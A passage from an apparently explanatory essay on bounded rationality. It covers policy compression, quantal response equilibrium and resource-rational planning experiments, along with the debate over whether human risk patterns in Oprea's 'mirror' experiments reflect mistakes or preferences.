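Policy compression applies the same mathematics to a decision maker who can see her situation and has learned what each action is worth in it. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, assume that she has limited capacity for adapting her actions to the situation. They measure the complexity of her policy by the mutual information between situations and actions. A policy that takes the same action in every situation has zero complexity, and the most complex policies take a different action in each. Unlike Matějka and McKay's chooser, whose problem would be solved if someone told her all the payoffs, this decision maker already knows them and is still limited by her capacity.

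One illustration has three equally common situations and three actions. The first action is right in the first two situations, the second is right in the third, and the last is never right. If a right action earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, then at β = 1 the best compressed policy takes the first action 94 per cent of the time in the first two situations and 69 per cent of the time in the third, where it is wrong.

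A Boltzmann-rational agent with the same β is right 58 per cent of the time in every situation and divides its errors evenly between the two wrong actions. The compressed policy never takes the useless action, and about six in seven of its errors consist of taking the shared action in the third situation. When β falls below about 0.69, the policy ignores the third situation. Experimenters can look for this difference in people's errors.

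The theory assumes that the decision maker considers every possible action. In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, Liu and Gershman (2025) treat the number of actions she considers as a separate limit. If she never thinks of the right action for some situation, more capacity for telling situations apart will not lead her to it.

### When other people also make mistakes

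Game theorists use Boltzmann-rational choice to model situations in which each person's payoff depends on what others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player does as well as possible given the others' strategies. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) replaced these perfect responses with noisy ones. Players favour actions with higher expected payoffs without always taking the best, and they expect the same of everyone else. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's choice probabilities are a noisy response to the other players' choice probabilities.

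A small traffic game, adapted from Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, shows the calculation. Two drivers each choose between a slow road worth 0.5 and a fast road worth 1.25 minus p, where p is the chance that the other driver takes it. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each takes the fast road with probability 0.75, which makes the roads equally good. With noisy choice, p must satisfy

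p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(0.75 − p)))

The solution is about 0.68 at β = 10 and about 0.55 at β = 1. Each driver's noise changes what the other should do, so an analyst has to solve for both drivers' probabilities together.

Goeree and colleagues remark that economists attribute the noise less often to limited thinking than to influences on the choice that the observer cannot see. If so, each driver may be choosing perfectly according to their own tastes, and nobody pays for information.

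Ortega and Lee prove that the free-energy formula also describes an agent playing against an imaginary adversary, who can lower the payoff of any action but is steeply penalized for doing so. The agent protects itself by spreading its choices across actions. Engineers also use the formula to keep a machine near a trusted base policy, because the machine's reward may be wrong. So if the formula fits someone's choices, that is weak evidence that limited computation caused them.

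### What a nat leaves out

Gottwald and Braun use KL divergence as a proxy for any resource, arguing that using more of a resource must go with processing more information. Ortega and colleagues likewise assume that one number, the inverse temperature, can summarize all of an agent's limits. These are strong assumptions. Suppose a contestant wins one prize for picking the larger of two forty-digit numbers and another for picking the one that is prime. If she would otherwise guess, learning either answer moves her from even odds to certainty, a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. But the first answer takes her a few seconds to find, while the second could take her a very long time without a computer.

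Time and nats grow at different rates, even in the random search that motivates the measure. If a million dishes are equally likely to come to mind and one is best, finding it takes a million draws on average. That is 11.6 days at one draw per second, but only 13.8 nats. Doubling the menu to two million would add another 11.6 days but only 0.7 nats. The measure also leaves out the effort of forming the base policy, though good habits may take years of practice.

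Part of the model holds despite this objection. Matějka and McKay point out that the choice rule keeps its form if the total cost rises with the information processed but not in proportion to it. λ is then the cost of one more nat at the optimum. But λ can differ from one problem to the next, so an estimate from one problem may not predict choices in another. And if the cost depends on something besides the amount of information, as it does for the contestant, the rule may not hold. To predict response times, Lai and Gershman had to add a term for how evenly the action probabilities were spread. In some of their conditions, people's policies grew more complex during learning while their responses got faster.

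### Duplicate options

The economist Gérard Debreu found a flaw in the Boltzmann-rational rule in 1960. A traveller who is indifferent between a bus and a train takes each half the time. If the bus company paints some of its red buses blue, the rule treats red bus, blue bus and train as three equally likely options, so the train's predicted share falls from a half to a third just because of the paint.

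The modeller can use the base policy to correct for duplicate options. If the café lists its curry under two names and the modeller divides the curry's base probability of 0.2 between them, the diner still orders curry 53 per cent of the time. If the modeller instead gives each listing the full 0.2 and rescales all the base probabilities to sum to one, the figure rises to 69 per cent. The modeller has to know which options are copies, because the formula doesn't specify them.

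In rational inattention, the chooser herself treats two actions as one if she knows they are always worth the same, so adding a copy does not change how often she takes the others. Matějka and McKay extend this to options that are only similar. Suppose the train is worth 0.5 for certain, and each of two buses is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. If the buses are always worth the same, she takes the train half the time. If exactly one bus is worth 1, she never takes the train and uses all her attention to find out which one it is.

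Adding an option can make the decision maker more likely to choose an existing one. Suppose she can take 0.5 for certain or a gamble that pays 1 in an unlikely state and nothing otherwise. She may find it best to take the 0.5 without investigating which state she is in. Now add a third option that pays a large sum in the likely state and loses the same amount in the unlikely one. Investigating becomes worthwhile, and when the evidence points to the unlikely state, she sometimes takes the gamble she previously ignored. This seems a sensible way to behave, but no model that only adds random noise to fixed utilities can produce it.

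### Errors that favour the worse option

The house owner who took $16,000 on day one because it sounded good next to his neighbour's $14,000 presents a different problem. Refusing was worth $17,700 on average. Suppose 80 out of 100 owners in his position accept. The Boltzmann-rational model cannot produce this rate, because it gives a probability of accepting of 1/(1 + exp(1,700β)), which is below one half for every positive β. Lowering β makes the owner's choices more random, but he remains more likely to refuse than to accept. Goeree and colleagues show that the better option remains the more likely choice under any noise that is independent and follows the same distribution for each option, because two equally good options must then each have a probability of one half.

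Owners can make this error if their base policy, which is how they would choose without thinking, favours accepting. With β at 0.001 per dollar, owners whose base policy is to accept about 96 per cent of the time end up accepting 80 per cent of the time. Higher stakes should reduce the error if owners pay a fixed price per nat, but not if they have a fixed budget of nats. If every price doubles, refusing is better by $3,400, and owners who pay a fixed price per nat accept only 42 per cent of the time, while those with a fixed budget still accept 80 per cent of the time.

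This flexibility can also keep the model from ruling out any behaviour p(a) that gives every action some probability. For any β, a base policy proportional to p(a) · exp(−βU(a)) makes that behaviour optimal. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge more generally that, for any policy, someone can construct an objective it maximises.

Economists have had the same dispute over quantal response equilibrium. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok argued in 2008 that it can rationalise any behaviour in any simultaneous-move game. Goeree and colleagues reply that this requires noise that differs between options or is correlated across them, whereas nearly all applied work assumes independent and identical noise. Their reply is fair, but the assumption that lets their model rule out some behaviour also prevents it from describing the house owners.

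Rational inattention and policy compression restrict the base policy differently, by requiring it to match what the agent does on average. For the house owners, a researcher would have to show that accepting the first decent offer is usually right in the sales the owners have experienced, or measure the owners' habits separately. Without such evidence, a base policy that favours accepting only restates the owners' mistake.

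## Testing whether people make good use of limited minds

A modeller who can choose any base policy can make any behaviour look like the best use of limited resources. The modeller has almost as much freedom if nobody knows how much a person minds the effort of thinking. Suppose a player in a planning game can look at parts of the board before she moves. She earns 8 points on average after five looks, 6 after two well-chosen looks, 4 after two badly chosen looks, and nothing if she doesn't look. If she would give up half a point to avoid the effort of one look, five looks are best. If she would give up one point, she should take two good looks, and if she would give up more than three, she shouldn't look at all. An experimenter who doesn't know how much she minds the effort can't fault any of these three choices.

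The experimenter can remove this freedom by setting the penalty for effort herself or measuring it in a separate task. She can also look for predictions that hold whatever the penalty is. For example, two badly chosen looks are never best in this game, because two good ones take the same effort and earn more. Ideally, rival models would make a different prediction. Those rivals should include simple heuristics, since a rule of thumb that ignores effort may predict people's choices just as well.

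### Planning with a price on every look

Psychologists can't see which moves a person considers in her head, so a game called Mouselab-MDP makes her click to consider one. The game shows a map of possible routes and hides the gain or loss at each stop until she clicks on it. The experimenter sets a fee for each click, so researchers don't have to estimate the cost of considering a move. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022) charges players a high or a low fee and varies the range of the rewards to test whether they learn to adjust how much they plan. *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (2024) scores each clicking strategy by its expected winnings minus its fees and calls the highest-scoring strategy resource-rational.

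Four experiments replaced the fee with a three-second wait after each click. In the first, 95 people steered a cartoon spider through a web for three moves, gaining or losing 5 or 10 points at every stop. They had to click outward from the spider's position. The researchers calculated the exact rule for when to stop thinking in this game and compared its predictions with those of 48 combinations of simple search orders and stopping rules, some of which included satisficing.

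Players earned 4.94 points more per round than they would have by clicking at random, and 0.92 points less than they could have earned with the same number of clicks. The second figure is especially useful because it doesn't depend on how much players mind waiting. The exact rule's predictions of individual clicks depend on each player's dislike of waiting, which the researchers had to estimate.

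The exact rule predicted the clicks of 45 players best. Versions of best-first search, which always looks further along the path that seems best so far, were a better fit for another 41. The two explanations are hard to tell apart here because best-first search comes close to the best possible score in this game. The second experiment, with 298 people, separated them better by changing where the large gains and losses lay. When these were at the first stop of each path, people tended to check the first stops before going deeper. When they were at the last stop, people tended to follow one path to its end before starting another. The exact rule predicts both patterns, which no single search order does.

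In the third experiment, 291 people could click anywhere. When the largest rewards lay at the end of the route, people most often looked there first. In seven of the eight environments across all four experiments, the exact rule predicted clicks better than the combinations of heuristics. The simpler one-step rule generally did poorly at earning points and at predicting what people did.

People also preferred to click in the order of travel, a preference the exact rule lacks. When the stakes were the same at every stop and they could click anywhere, 92 per cent of their clicks followed that order, compared with 76 per cent for the rule. This hardly reduced their winnings. In the fourth experiment, 93 people planned a road trip by typing in the names of cities to see hotel prices. They showed the same preference, and the exact rule predicted their searches best only after the researchers added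 the preference to the model.

The experimenter creates the limit in these experiments by imposing the wait, and keeps every revealed number on the screen. The results are good evidence that people can adapt their planning to this limit when they have had practice and get immediate feedback, but weaker evidence that the shortcuts people use in their heads suit the real effort of thinking.

### Planning when chance interferes

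In *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026) measured how long people took to plan in their heads. The 300 players moved down a triangle of treasure chests labelled 1 to 9, going left or right at each step. For 100 players, some chests gave a random amount regardless of the label. For another 100, chests further down could change value after each move. For the last 100, the game sometimes reversed the direction they chose. Every player faced five levels of randomness and knew which one applied.

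A plan is worth less when chance is likely to upset it, so a player who weighs effort against gain should think less as randomness increases. Players in all three groups did so, taking a third to a half less time before their first move at the highest level of randomness than at the lowest.

Lei and colleagues also compared models of the players' choices. In the models that fitted best, a player looks only a few steps ahead, treats the labels as certain, and responds less strongly to differences in value (a lower β) as randomness increases. Models in which players calculate true expected values fitted worse, partly because players still preferred higher labels when the labels no longer affected their expected earnings.

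The falling β is weak evidence of reduced effort. If half the chests pay a random amount, a difference of 4 between two labels is worth only 2 on average, so a player who calculated perfectly would also respond half as strongly to the labels. Preferring high labels in a completely random game is a mistake, but players lose nothing by it, because every path pays the same on average. The thinking times are better evidence, but Lei and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory, and players might also hurry because a game of chance bores them.

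### Which mistakes people make

Policy compression predicts that people's errors will lean toward the actions they take most often overall. Lai and Gershman tested this on 200 people, who learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. They compared the theory with two learning models that do not penalize complexity, one of which includes a separate short-term memory.

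In one task, the same key was right for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had a second key that was just as good. On those two pictures, people preferred the shared key by about a third of a standard deviation, whereas both rival models predict that people will use the two good keys equally often. In another task, one picture appeared three times as often as each of the others. When people made errors on the rarer pictures, they favoured the key that was right for the common one, although this effect was smaller.

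The third task varied the time limit. The same key was correct for two of the pictures. When the limit fell from two seconds to one, people wrongly pressed that key more often for the remaining picture, but they did not make the corresponding error more often for the other two. Neither rival model predicts this pattern.

A plain habit of repeating the key one has pressed most would produce similar results, though, and neither rival includes one. Lai and Gershman's theory treats the habit as an efficient use of limited capacity. But most of their participants earned less than the best policy of the same complexity would have, so limited capacity can't be the whole explanation.

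Liu and Gershman used a harder version with six pictures and seven keys. Six of the keys each earned 1 point for one picture and lost 0.18 points for any other. The seventh, a safe key, earned 0.2 points for any picture. People had two seconds, one second or half a second to respond, and lost a point if they were late. As Liu and Gershman had predicted when they registered the study, people with less time used fewer keys, relied more on the safe one and adapted their choices less to the picture. Most of the 75 people they analysed earned close to the maximum possible for policies as complex as theirs.

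However, 13 of the 75 people earned clearly less than the 0.2 points per trial they would have got by always pressing the safe key. They used six or seven keys, mostly ignoring the picture, and pressing a number key at random earns less than 0.02 points on average. A limit on policy complexity can't explain this, because always pressing the safe key is the simplest possible policy. Liu and Gershman suggest that these people misjudged what each key was worth, and their simulations show that such errors can produce large losses. Liu and Gershman had also excluded 26 people for missing too many deadlines, which may have removed others who coped badly with time pressure.

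### Reading against the clock

Reading is a more natural test because people have practised it for years. In *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour*, Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a simulated reader with limited vision and memory. It decides where to look within a word, which word to look at next and which sentence to reread. They trained it to understand as much as possible while spending little time and effort on eye movements, then compared it with eight datasets from human readers.

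Like people, the simulated reader skips short and common words more often and goes back more often to difficult ones, though not always to the same degree. People went back with a probability of 0.19 when the material was grammatically ambiguous and 0.07 when it was not. For the simulated reader, the probabilities were 0.13 and 0.09.

For one of the datasets, Bai and colleagues recruited 39 people to read texts in 30, 60 or 90 seconds. With 30 seconds rather than 90, people read faster (191 words per minute vs 166), skipped more words (39 per cent vs 31), went back about half as often, and answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly (59 per cent vs 83). The simulated reader changed in the same direction on all of these measures.

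Bai and colleagues report a correlation of 0.9999 between the human and simulated averages. This is less impressive than it looks because the calculation combines three reading speeds, all above 160 words per minute, with twelve other averages between 0 and 1. A model that always read at 176 words per minute and scored zero on the other twelve measures would also have a correlation above 0.99.

Their experiments with the simulated reader's limits are more informative. With unlimited memory, it answered 85 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 72 per cent for people, and went back less than a sixth as often. This suggests that people reread partly because they can't remember everything. But all five comparison models were altered versions of the same simulated reader, so the test shows which parts of the model matter, but not whether it predicts reading better than a simple heuristic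 would.

### A budget spent unevenly

*Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation* (Vidal, Damiani and colleagues, 2025) reports a departure from the best strategy that is harder to attribute to limited minds. The 40 participants bought apricots in lots of 100, each time choosing one of 20 suppliers of unknown quality. Before each purchase, they could test suppliers by spending coins on single apricots. They had a fixed budget for 10 or 20 purchases, with an average of two, three or four coins per purchase. Half the participants faced mostly good suppliers and the other half mostly bad ones. Because the scarce resource is coins, researchers can work out the best strategy from the rules of the game, without estimating how much the effort of thinking matters to people.

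Within a single purchase, people did well, spreading their coins over about the best number of suppliers. They did less well at dividing the budget between purchases. An even split is best in every condition except the one with mostly bad suppliers and two coins per purchase. In that condition, a buyer should skip some tests to save coins for better ones later, which raises the average from 33.0 good apricots to 34.3. People departed from the even split on 40 per cent of purchases, more often than they would have under the best strategy. With two coins per purchase, they skipped testing about as often when most suppliers were good as when most were bad, even though skipping was a mistake when most were good.

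They usually did this on purpose, since they still had coins left in 84 per cent of the cases in which they skipped testing. They were also more likely to switch between testing and skipping after a disappointing purchase (14 per cent of the time) than after a good one (10 per cent), although the game drew new suppliers for every purchase. Splitting the coins evenly takes only simple division, and the screen always showed how many coins and purchases remained, so limits on memory or calculation don't obviously explain these choices. People lost only about 3 per cent of what they could have earned.

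Vidal and colleagues explain the extra variation by adding three motives to the model. Buyers may want a test that produces a clear winner, dislike buying untested fruit, and value varying their spending for its own sake. Vidal and colleagues estimated the weight of each motive from the same choices that the motives were supposed to explain.

Vidal and colleagues include a bonus for variety, which they measure by entropy. Maximising reward plus this bonus gives the same exponential formula as Boltzmann-rational choice, adjusted here for the budget. A buyer who values variety could therefore divide their coins in the same proportions as one who makes random errors.

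In a 2018 review, Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison argued that people also often make suboptimal perceptual decisions, for instance in how they trade speed against accuracy. They recommended that researchers stop debating whether such decisions are optimal and focus on explaining how people make them.

### Can the right costs excuse anything?

The main criticism of resource rationality is that a modeller can make it fit any result by adding another penalty. In the planning game, two badly chosen looks were never best, whatever the deduction per look. But the modeller could claim that choosing looks well, whether two or five, takes extra effort equivalent to losing 2.5 points. With one point deducted per look, the player then nets 2 points from two bad looks, 1.5 from two good ones and 0.5 from five, so the two bad looks become optimal. The modeller can make any behaviour optimal in this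 way by giving every better alternative a penalty larger than its advantage.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that resource-rational analysis is a method for building models and doesn't assert that people are optimal. On this view, a failed prediction counts against a particular model, just as a badly fitting line counts against one regression, not regression in general. This is a fair defence of the method, but if no result can count against it, its successes can't establish that people's errors come from their limits. That conclusion has to rest on particular models that could have failed.

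Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, argues that the failures make optimal models useful. He compares this use of them to research on gravity after Newton. Astronomers calculated how the planets would move under the forces they knew about, and treated any discrepancy as evidence of something they had left out. In the same way, a psychologist can calculate the best behaviour under the known limits and use the discrepancies to look for unknown ones. Once she adds a new limit to the model, she can repeat the process with the discrepancies that remain.

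Fleig-Goldstein contrasts this with the "rational analysis" that John Anderson proposed in 1990. Researchers using Anderson's approach looked for a fit between a person's goals, environment and behaviour, without including her mental resources. If they couldn't find one after revising their account of these three things, the approach offered no principle for what to try next.

Astronomy also shows how this strategy can mislead. In the 1840s, irregularities in the orbit of Uranus led astronomers to Neptune. Irregularities in the orbit of Mercury later led them to propose another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. Newton's theory was slightly wrong, and only general relativity explained Mercury's orbit. Astronomers could distinguish the two cases because they could look for the planets.

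A proposed mental limit needs a similar test in a task other than the one that suggested it. The preference for looking at stops in the order of travel passes a modest version of this test, since it appeared in both the spider game and the road trip. Vidal and colleagues inferred the three motives in the apricot game from the same game they were trying to explain, so those motives don't pass.

### Limits, effort and irrationality

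Even when a model of limited capacity fits people's choices well, the limit may reflect how much effort they are willing to make rather than what they can do. In Lai and Gershman's study, people who used complex policies in one task tended to use them in the others, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.57. This could mean that each person has a fairly stable capacity, or that some people are consistently more willing to make an effort. Lai and Gershman say their experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Paying people more for right answers would help distinguish them, because someone who had been unwilling to make the effort should then use a more complex policy, while someone already at the limit of her capacity could not.

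The difference matters for the slogan "limits, not irrationality". If effort is unpleasant enough, a person who could easily do better but doesn't bother is still resource-rational, but it would be misleading to say that she couldn't have done better. The owner who took $16,000 for his house on an idle afternoon might be such a person, or he might have made a mistake.

The experiments give good reason to think that people adjust sensibly when time is short or information takes effort to get, but they don't justify blaming every mistake on limits. People may also do worse in everyday life than in these experiments. Participants in the planning games learned the rules in advance, practised, and saw the result of each choice within seconds. In contrast, people may sell a house only a few times in their lives, and they never find out what the next buyer would have offered.

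## Telling a mistake from a preference

The owner who took $16,000 on an idle afternoon may simply dislike risk. If he had refused and then followed the best policy, he would have had a 30 per cent chance of getting $25,000, a 45 per cent chance of $16,000 and a 25 per cent chance of $12,000. The average is $17,700, but he has reason to go by the average only if an extra dollar is worth the same to him at every price. If he would hate to end up with $12,000, he may prefer to take the $16,000.

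If we confuse a person's preferences with mistakes, we will either try to correct choices that need no correcting or leave the person to repeat real mistakes. Economists have recently argued over whether mistakes or preferences explain some of the best-documented oddities in how people choose among gambles.

### The fourfold pattern

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky described how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. When a gain is likely, people tend to prefer a smaller sum for certain, yet they will pay more than $2.50 for a 10 per cent chance of $25. With losses they do the reverse, gambling to escape a likely loss and paying more than the expected loss to avoid an unlikely one. Economists call this the fourfold pattern. Prospect theory attributes it to probability weighting, in which people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller.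 The theory also includes loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, which leads many people to refuse a coin toss that would win them $14 or lose them $10.

These descriptions don't explain why people choose this way. The choices may reflect what people actually want, or people may find it hard to work out what a gamble is worth to them and use shortcuts instead.

### Gambles with the risk removed

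Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tried to separate the two explanations by taking away the risk. He showed people sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 holding $25 and 10 holding nothing. In the lottery version, he paid the contents of one box opened at random, which gave a 90 per cent chance of $25. In the version he called the lottery's "mirror", he paid the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. People priced each version by going down a list of rising dollar amounts and marking where they began to prefer the money to the boxes. Someone who dislikes risk has a good reason to price the lottery below $22.50, but nobody has a good reason to price the mirror below that, because it is just $22.50 described in a roundabout way.

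The 184 people in the main version priced lotteries and mirrors almost alike. They priced mirrors with few full boxes too high and mirrors with many full boxes too low, and did the opposite with losses. The fourfold pattern was 97 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong. Loss aversion is especially odd in mirrors, because anyone who rejects the mirror of the coin toss that wins $14 or loses $10 turns down a certain gain of $2.

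People who showed these patterns strongly in mirrors also tended to show them strongly in lotteries (a correlation of 0.62). Only 14 per cent of people showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors. If the patterns came purely from attitudes to risk, everyone would be in that group.

Oprea blamed complexity, meaning the effort or difficulty of working out what something is worth. Arithmetic did not seem to be the obstacle, because using four boxes instead of 100 hardly changed the results. He suggested that people avoid thinking the problem through and settle for a rough valuation. When he offered university students five times as much money, the fourfold pattern was weaker in both versions. This fits his account, but he changed the people and the pay at the same time. He concluded that the patterns are largely mistakes and that policymakers should not treat them as a guide to what people want.

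### Confusion, carelessness and shortcuts

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed Oprea's data and attributed the results to a confusing experiment. Before pricing anything, participants answered questions about what a set of boxes would pay, and 75 per cent got at least one wrong. Among the other 25 per cent, the median price of a mirror was at or near its true value, while median lottery prices still followed prospect theory. Simonsohn added on the research blog Data Colada that 21 per cent of Oprea's subjects, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies, gave incoherent prices, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance of it.

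Careless answers can produce the fourfold pattern even without risk. Suppose four people in five price every mirror correctly and the fifth picks a number at random between $0 and $25, which averages $12.50. The mean price of a mirror worth $2.50 is then $4.50, and the mean price of one worth $22.50 is $20.50. The same carelessness about losses produces the other half of the pattern. The median price is correct in every case. If the same people also price lotteries carelessly, the errors on mirrors and lotteries will be correlated.

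Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objected to the switch from means to medians. Even among people who answered every question correctly, mean mirror prices differed from the true values in the direction prospect theory predicts for lotteries, and about three quarters of individual errors went the same way. The correlation between mirrors and lotteries also held in this group. He added that the questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that the software corrected each wrong answer before they could go on. The error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last, and only 10 per cent of people consistently answered as if a mirror were a lottery. In his view, wrong answers mostly identify people who make little effort.

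Both sides can be right about the averages. Most people who understood the questions priced mirrors correctly, and the rest erred mainly in one direction. But the direction of their errors is weak evidence of any particular shortcut, because someone who picks a price at random between $0 and $25 for a mirror worth $2.50 will go too high 90 per cent of the time.

In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea accepts that people may have priced the boxes carelessly or drifted towards the middle of the list. He says that mirrors were designed to detect this behaviour, which he counts as a response to complexity. He and Simonsohn disagree about whether it also explains the results of earlier research. Simonsohn thinks it doesn't, partly because earlier subjects were much more coherent. Many earlier studies also asked people to choose between, say, $2.50 and a 10 per cent chance of $25. Random answers to that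 question push the results towards an even split rather than the fourfold pattern.

The evidence from simple choices between mirrors is mixed. Simonsohn reports an experiment by George Wu in which people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones, but showed no such difference with mirrors. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose between mirrors much as they chose between lotteries.

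### Does an error shared with riskless tasks count against prospect theory?

In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that the pattern can appear without risk but rejects Oprea's inference from it. Kahneman and Tversky based prospect theory on general features of perception, such as greater sensitivity to changes than to levels, and expected these to operate outside gambling. They also wrote that the departures from expected utility must have "normatively unacceptable consequences". Finding the same irrational pattern in a riskless task therefore supports their theory.

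Wakker traces much of the confusion to the word "preference". Economists usually use it to mean whatever a person's choices reveal, sensible or not. In a footnote, Oprea reserves it for the ranking that matters to the person's welfare. A habit of overpaying for long shots is a preference in the usual sense even if it comes from muddled thinking, but it may not be one in Oprea's sense.

This is a fair objection to reading the experiment as a refutation of prospect theory, and Oprea says he did not intend it as one. The objection doesn't settle whether the pattern is a mistake, however. Kahneman and Tversky thought it was irrational, but someone who pays $4 for a 10 per cent chance of $25 may enjoy the hope of winning and stand by her choice after seeing that the gamble returns $2.50 on average.

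### Mistakes and improvable choices

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable*, replace "mistake" with a term that is easier to apply. A choice is improvable if a planner who had the same information, fully knew the chooser's aims and could optimise perfectly would choose differently. Every mistake is improvable, but some improvable choices are not mistakes, because the shortcut behind them may have been worth taking. The agent who took the $0-or-$12 option without paying $3 to work out its value was right to do so. But whenever the option turned out to be worth nothing, her choice was improvable, because a perfect optimiser would have worked that out from the same information and taken the $5. Oprea acknowledges that his word "mistake" covers both kinds of improvable choice.

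Bernheim and colleagues divide the ways a decision can go wrong into three:

- In a characterisation failure, the chooser misunderstands what her options are or what they lead to. The house owner might not realise that he can refuse today's offer and still sell tomorrow.
- In a judgment failure, she ranks the outcomes by something other than her true aims.
- In an optimisation failure, she understands her options and has the right aims, but doesn't find or choose the option that serves them best.

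They doubt that anyone can prove a judgment failure. Suppose a critic says that people who drink a lot of soda give too little weight to their health. The critic might show that these drinkers have never considered the health risks or are mistaken about them, but those are characterisation failures. If someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the soda is worth it, no further fact will show that she is wrong. Researchers can test for characterisation failures by asking people what they understand. Optimisation failures are harder to detect, because a person can describe her options perfectly and still choose badly among them.

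### Three tests that disagree

Bernheim and colleagues tested three ways of detecting improvable choices on more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They studied two habits that economists have long argued about, but not the fourfold pattern or loss aversion, and they used choices instead of prices.

The first habit is avoiding small risks. People chose between a sure amount and a gamble that could win them $30. The sure amount was always $1 more or less than the gamble's average payout. Someone who cared only about the average payout would take the sure amount half the time, but people took it about three quarters of the time.

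The second is the common ratio effect. Suppose someone chooses between a sure $23 and an 80 per cent chance of $30. Dividing both chances by five changes the options to a 20 per cent chance of $23 and a 16 per cent chance of $30. People picked the safer option about 16 percentage points less often after such a change. An expected-utility maximiser would not switch, because the change only mixes the same third gamble, a payment of nothing, into both options.

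One test checked whether people understood their options by asking them to fill in each option's possible payoffs and their probabilities. They made errors in only 11 per cent of the risky tasks, and both habits were stronger when they made none, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to cause either. But the test misses many mistakes. In riskless versions of the tasks, which have a correct answer, a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had filled in everything correctly.

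Another test used people's confidence in their choices. When they rated their confidence below 50 out of 100, they took the safe option 43 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent when they were more confident. By this test, the gamble is more likely to be the mistake.

The last test used Oprea's method, which looks for the same pattern in riskless tasks. At first the results pointed the other way, because people favoured a plainly stated amount over one they had to calculate, much as they favoured a sure amount over a gamble. Then Bernheim and colleagues made it clearer that the riskless tasks involved no risk. In one version, people described each option before choosing instead of after making all their choices. In another, a red box reminded them that there was no risk.

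| Version | Took the sure amount (risky) | Took the plain amount (riskless) | Common ratio effect (risky) | Same effect (riskless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described options after all choices | 76% | 64% | 17 points | 14 points |
| Described options before each choice | 74% | 55% | 15 points | 6 points |
| Saw a reminder that there was no risk | 77% | 56% | 14 points | 8 points |

The benchmark in the third column is 50 per cent because the plain amount was the better choice half the time. Both habits stayed strong in the risky tasks and largely faded in the riskless ones. Some people described the options before choosing, and their descriptions show why. In 12 per cent of the riskless tasks, they described at least one option as a gamble. They took the plain amount 71 per cent of the time in those tasks, compared with 53 per cent in the other riskless tasks.

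Bernheim and colleagues also ran a version with 1,200 people that presented risky and riskless tasks identically, as Oprea had. With reminders, people took the plain amount 53 per cent of the time. They still chose wrongly in 27 per cent of the riskless tasks, but their errors no longer looked like a dislike of risk.

These results also bear on Oprea's claim that wrong answers to the training questions reveal low effort. If lazy shortcuts caused the patterns, people who answered every question correctly should have avoided risk less. In the main experiment they avoided it slightly more, taking the sure amount 77 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the others. People who got training questions wrong were also more likely to mistake riskless tasks for gambles later, even though the researchers had corrected them. But in Oprea's own data, people who made more training errors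 followed prospect theory more strongly in lotteries. The two experiments used different tasks and questions, so neither result refutes the other.

### What low confidence means

Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they had not been fully confident in their choices. For half of the risky choices, the main reason was that they couldn't know what they would get. In just 22 per cent of cases, the reasons implied that people thought they might have chosen badly. The researchers concluded that people often report low confidence because they are unsure of the outcome rather than of their decision.

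Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, replied that an uncertain outcome can make the decision itself difficult. They repeated the survey with 206 people and added a question. In 74 per cent of the answers that put not knowing the outcome first, the person said that this had made them unsure which option they preferred. Enke and Graeber also found, in a large set of repeated choices, that people contradicted themselves more often when a lottery's payoffs varied more. This is good evidence that risk makes choosing harder. But Bernheim and colleagues estimate that people cited not knowing the outcome for 50 per cent of their choices when they took the gamble and 26 per cent when they took the sure amount. Some of them were therefore probably just worried about losing.

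Enke and Graeber say that researchers never proposed confidence as a general test for mistakes, and they suggest that some choices fall between mistakes and preferences. A person may not know exactly how much she dislikes risk, and may choose as sensibly as that doubt allows. A planner who shared her doubt could not improve on her choice, but the choice doesn't reveal a settled taste either.

### What riskless tasks can't settle

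Nobody has established whether people who fully understand mirrors still show the fourfold pattern and loss aversion when they price them. Wakker expects they will, given the right incentives, instructions and level of difficulty.

Even a clear answer would not show whether the same patterns in lotteries are mistakes. People who understand mirrors might price them correctly and still need shortcuts for lotteries, because risk can make a problem harder. Oprea cites a study by Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa in which people overbid for an object of uncertain value, and the rate of overbidding fell by 20 percentage points when the researchers replaced the uncertain value with its average. Alternatively, people might price mirrors just as they price lotteries because they use their real attitudes to risk as a shortcut for an awkward calculation. Bernheim and colleagues found limited support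 for this possibility. In that case, the lottery prices would still reflect what people want, and only the mirror prices would be mistakes.

A shortcut can also make a choice look more rational than it is. Bernheim and colleagues imagine someone who dislikes even small risks but finds it tiring to weigh them, so she chooses by average payoff. She looks like a perfect expected-value maximiser, yet she could choose better, and we could not discover this by asking her what the options pay.

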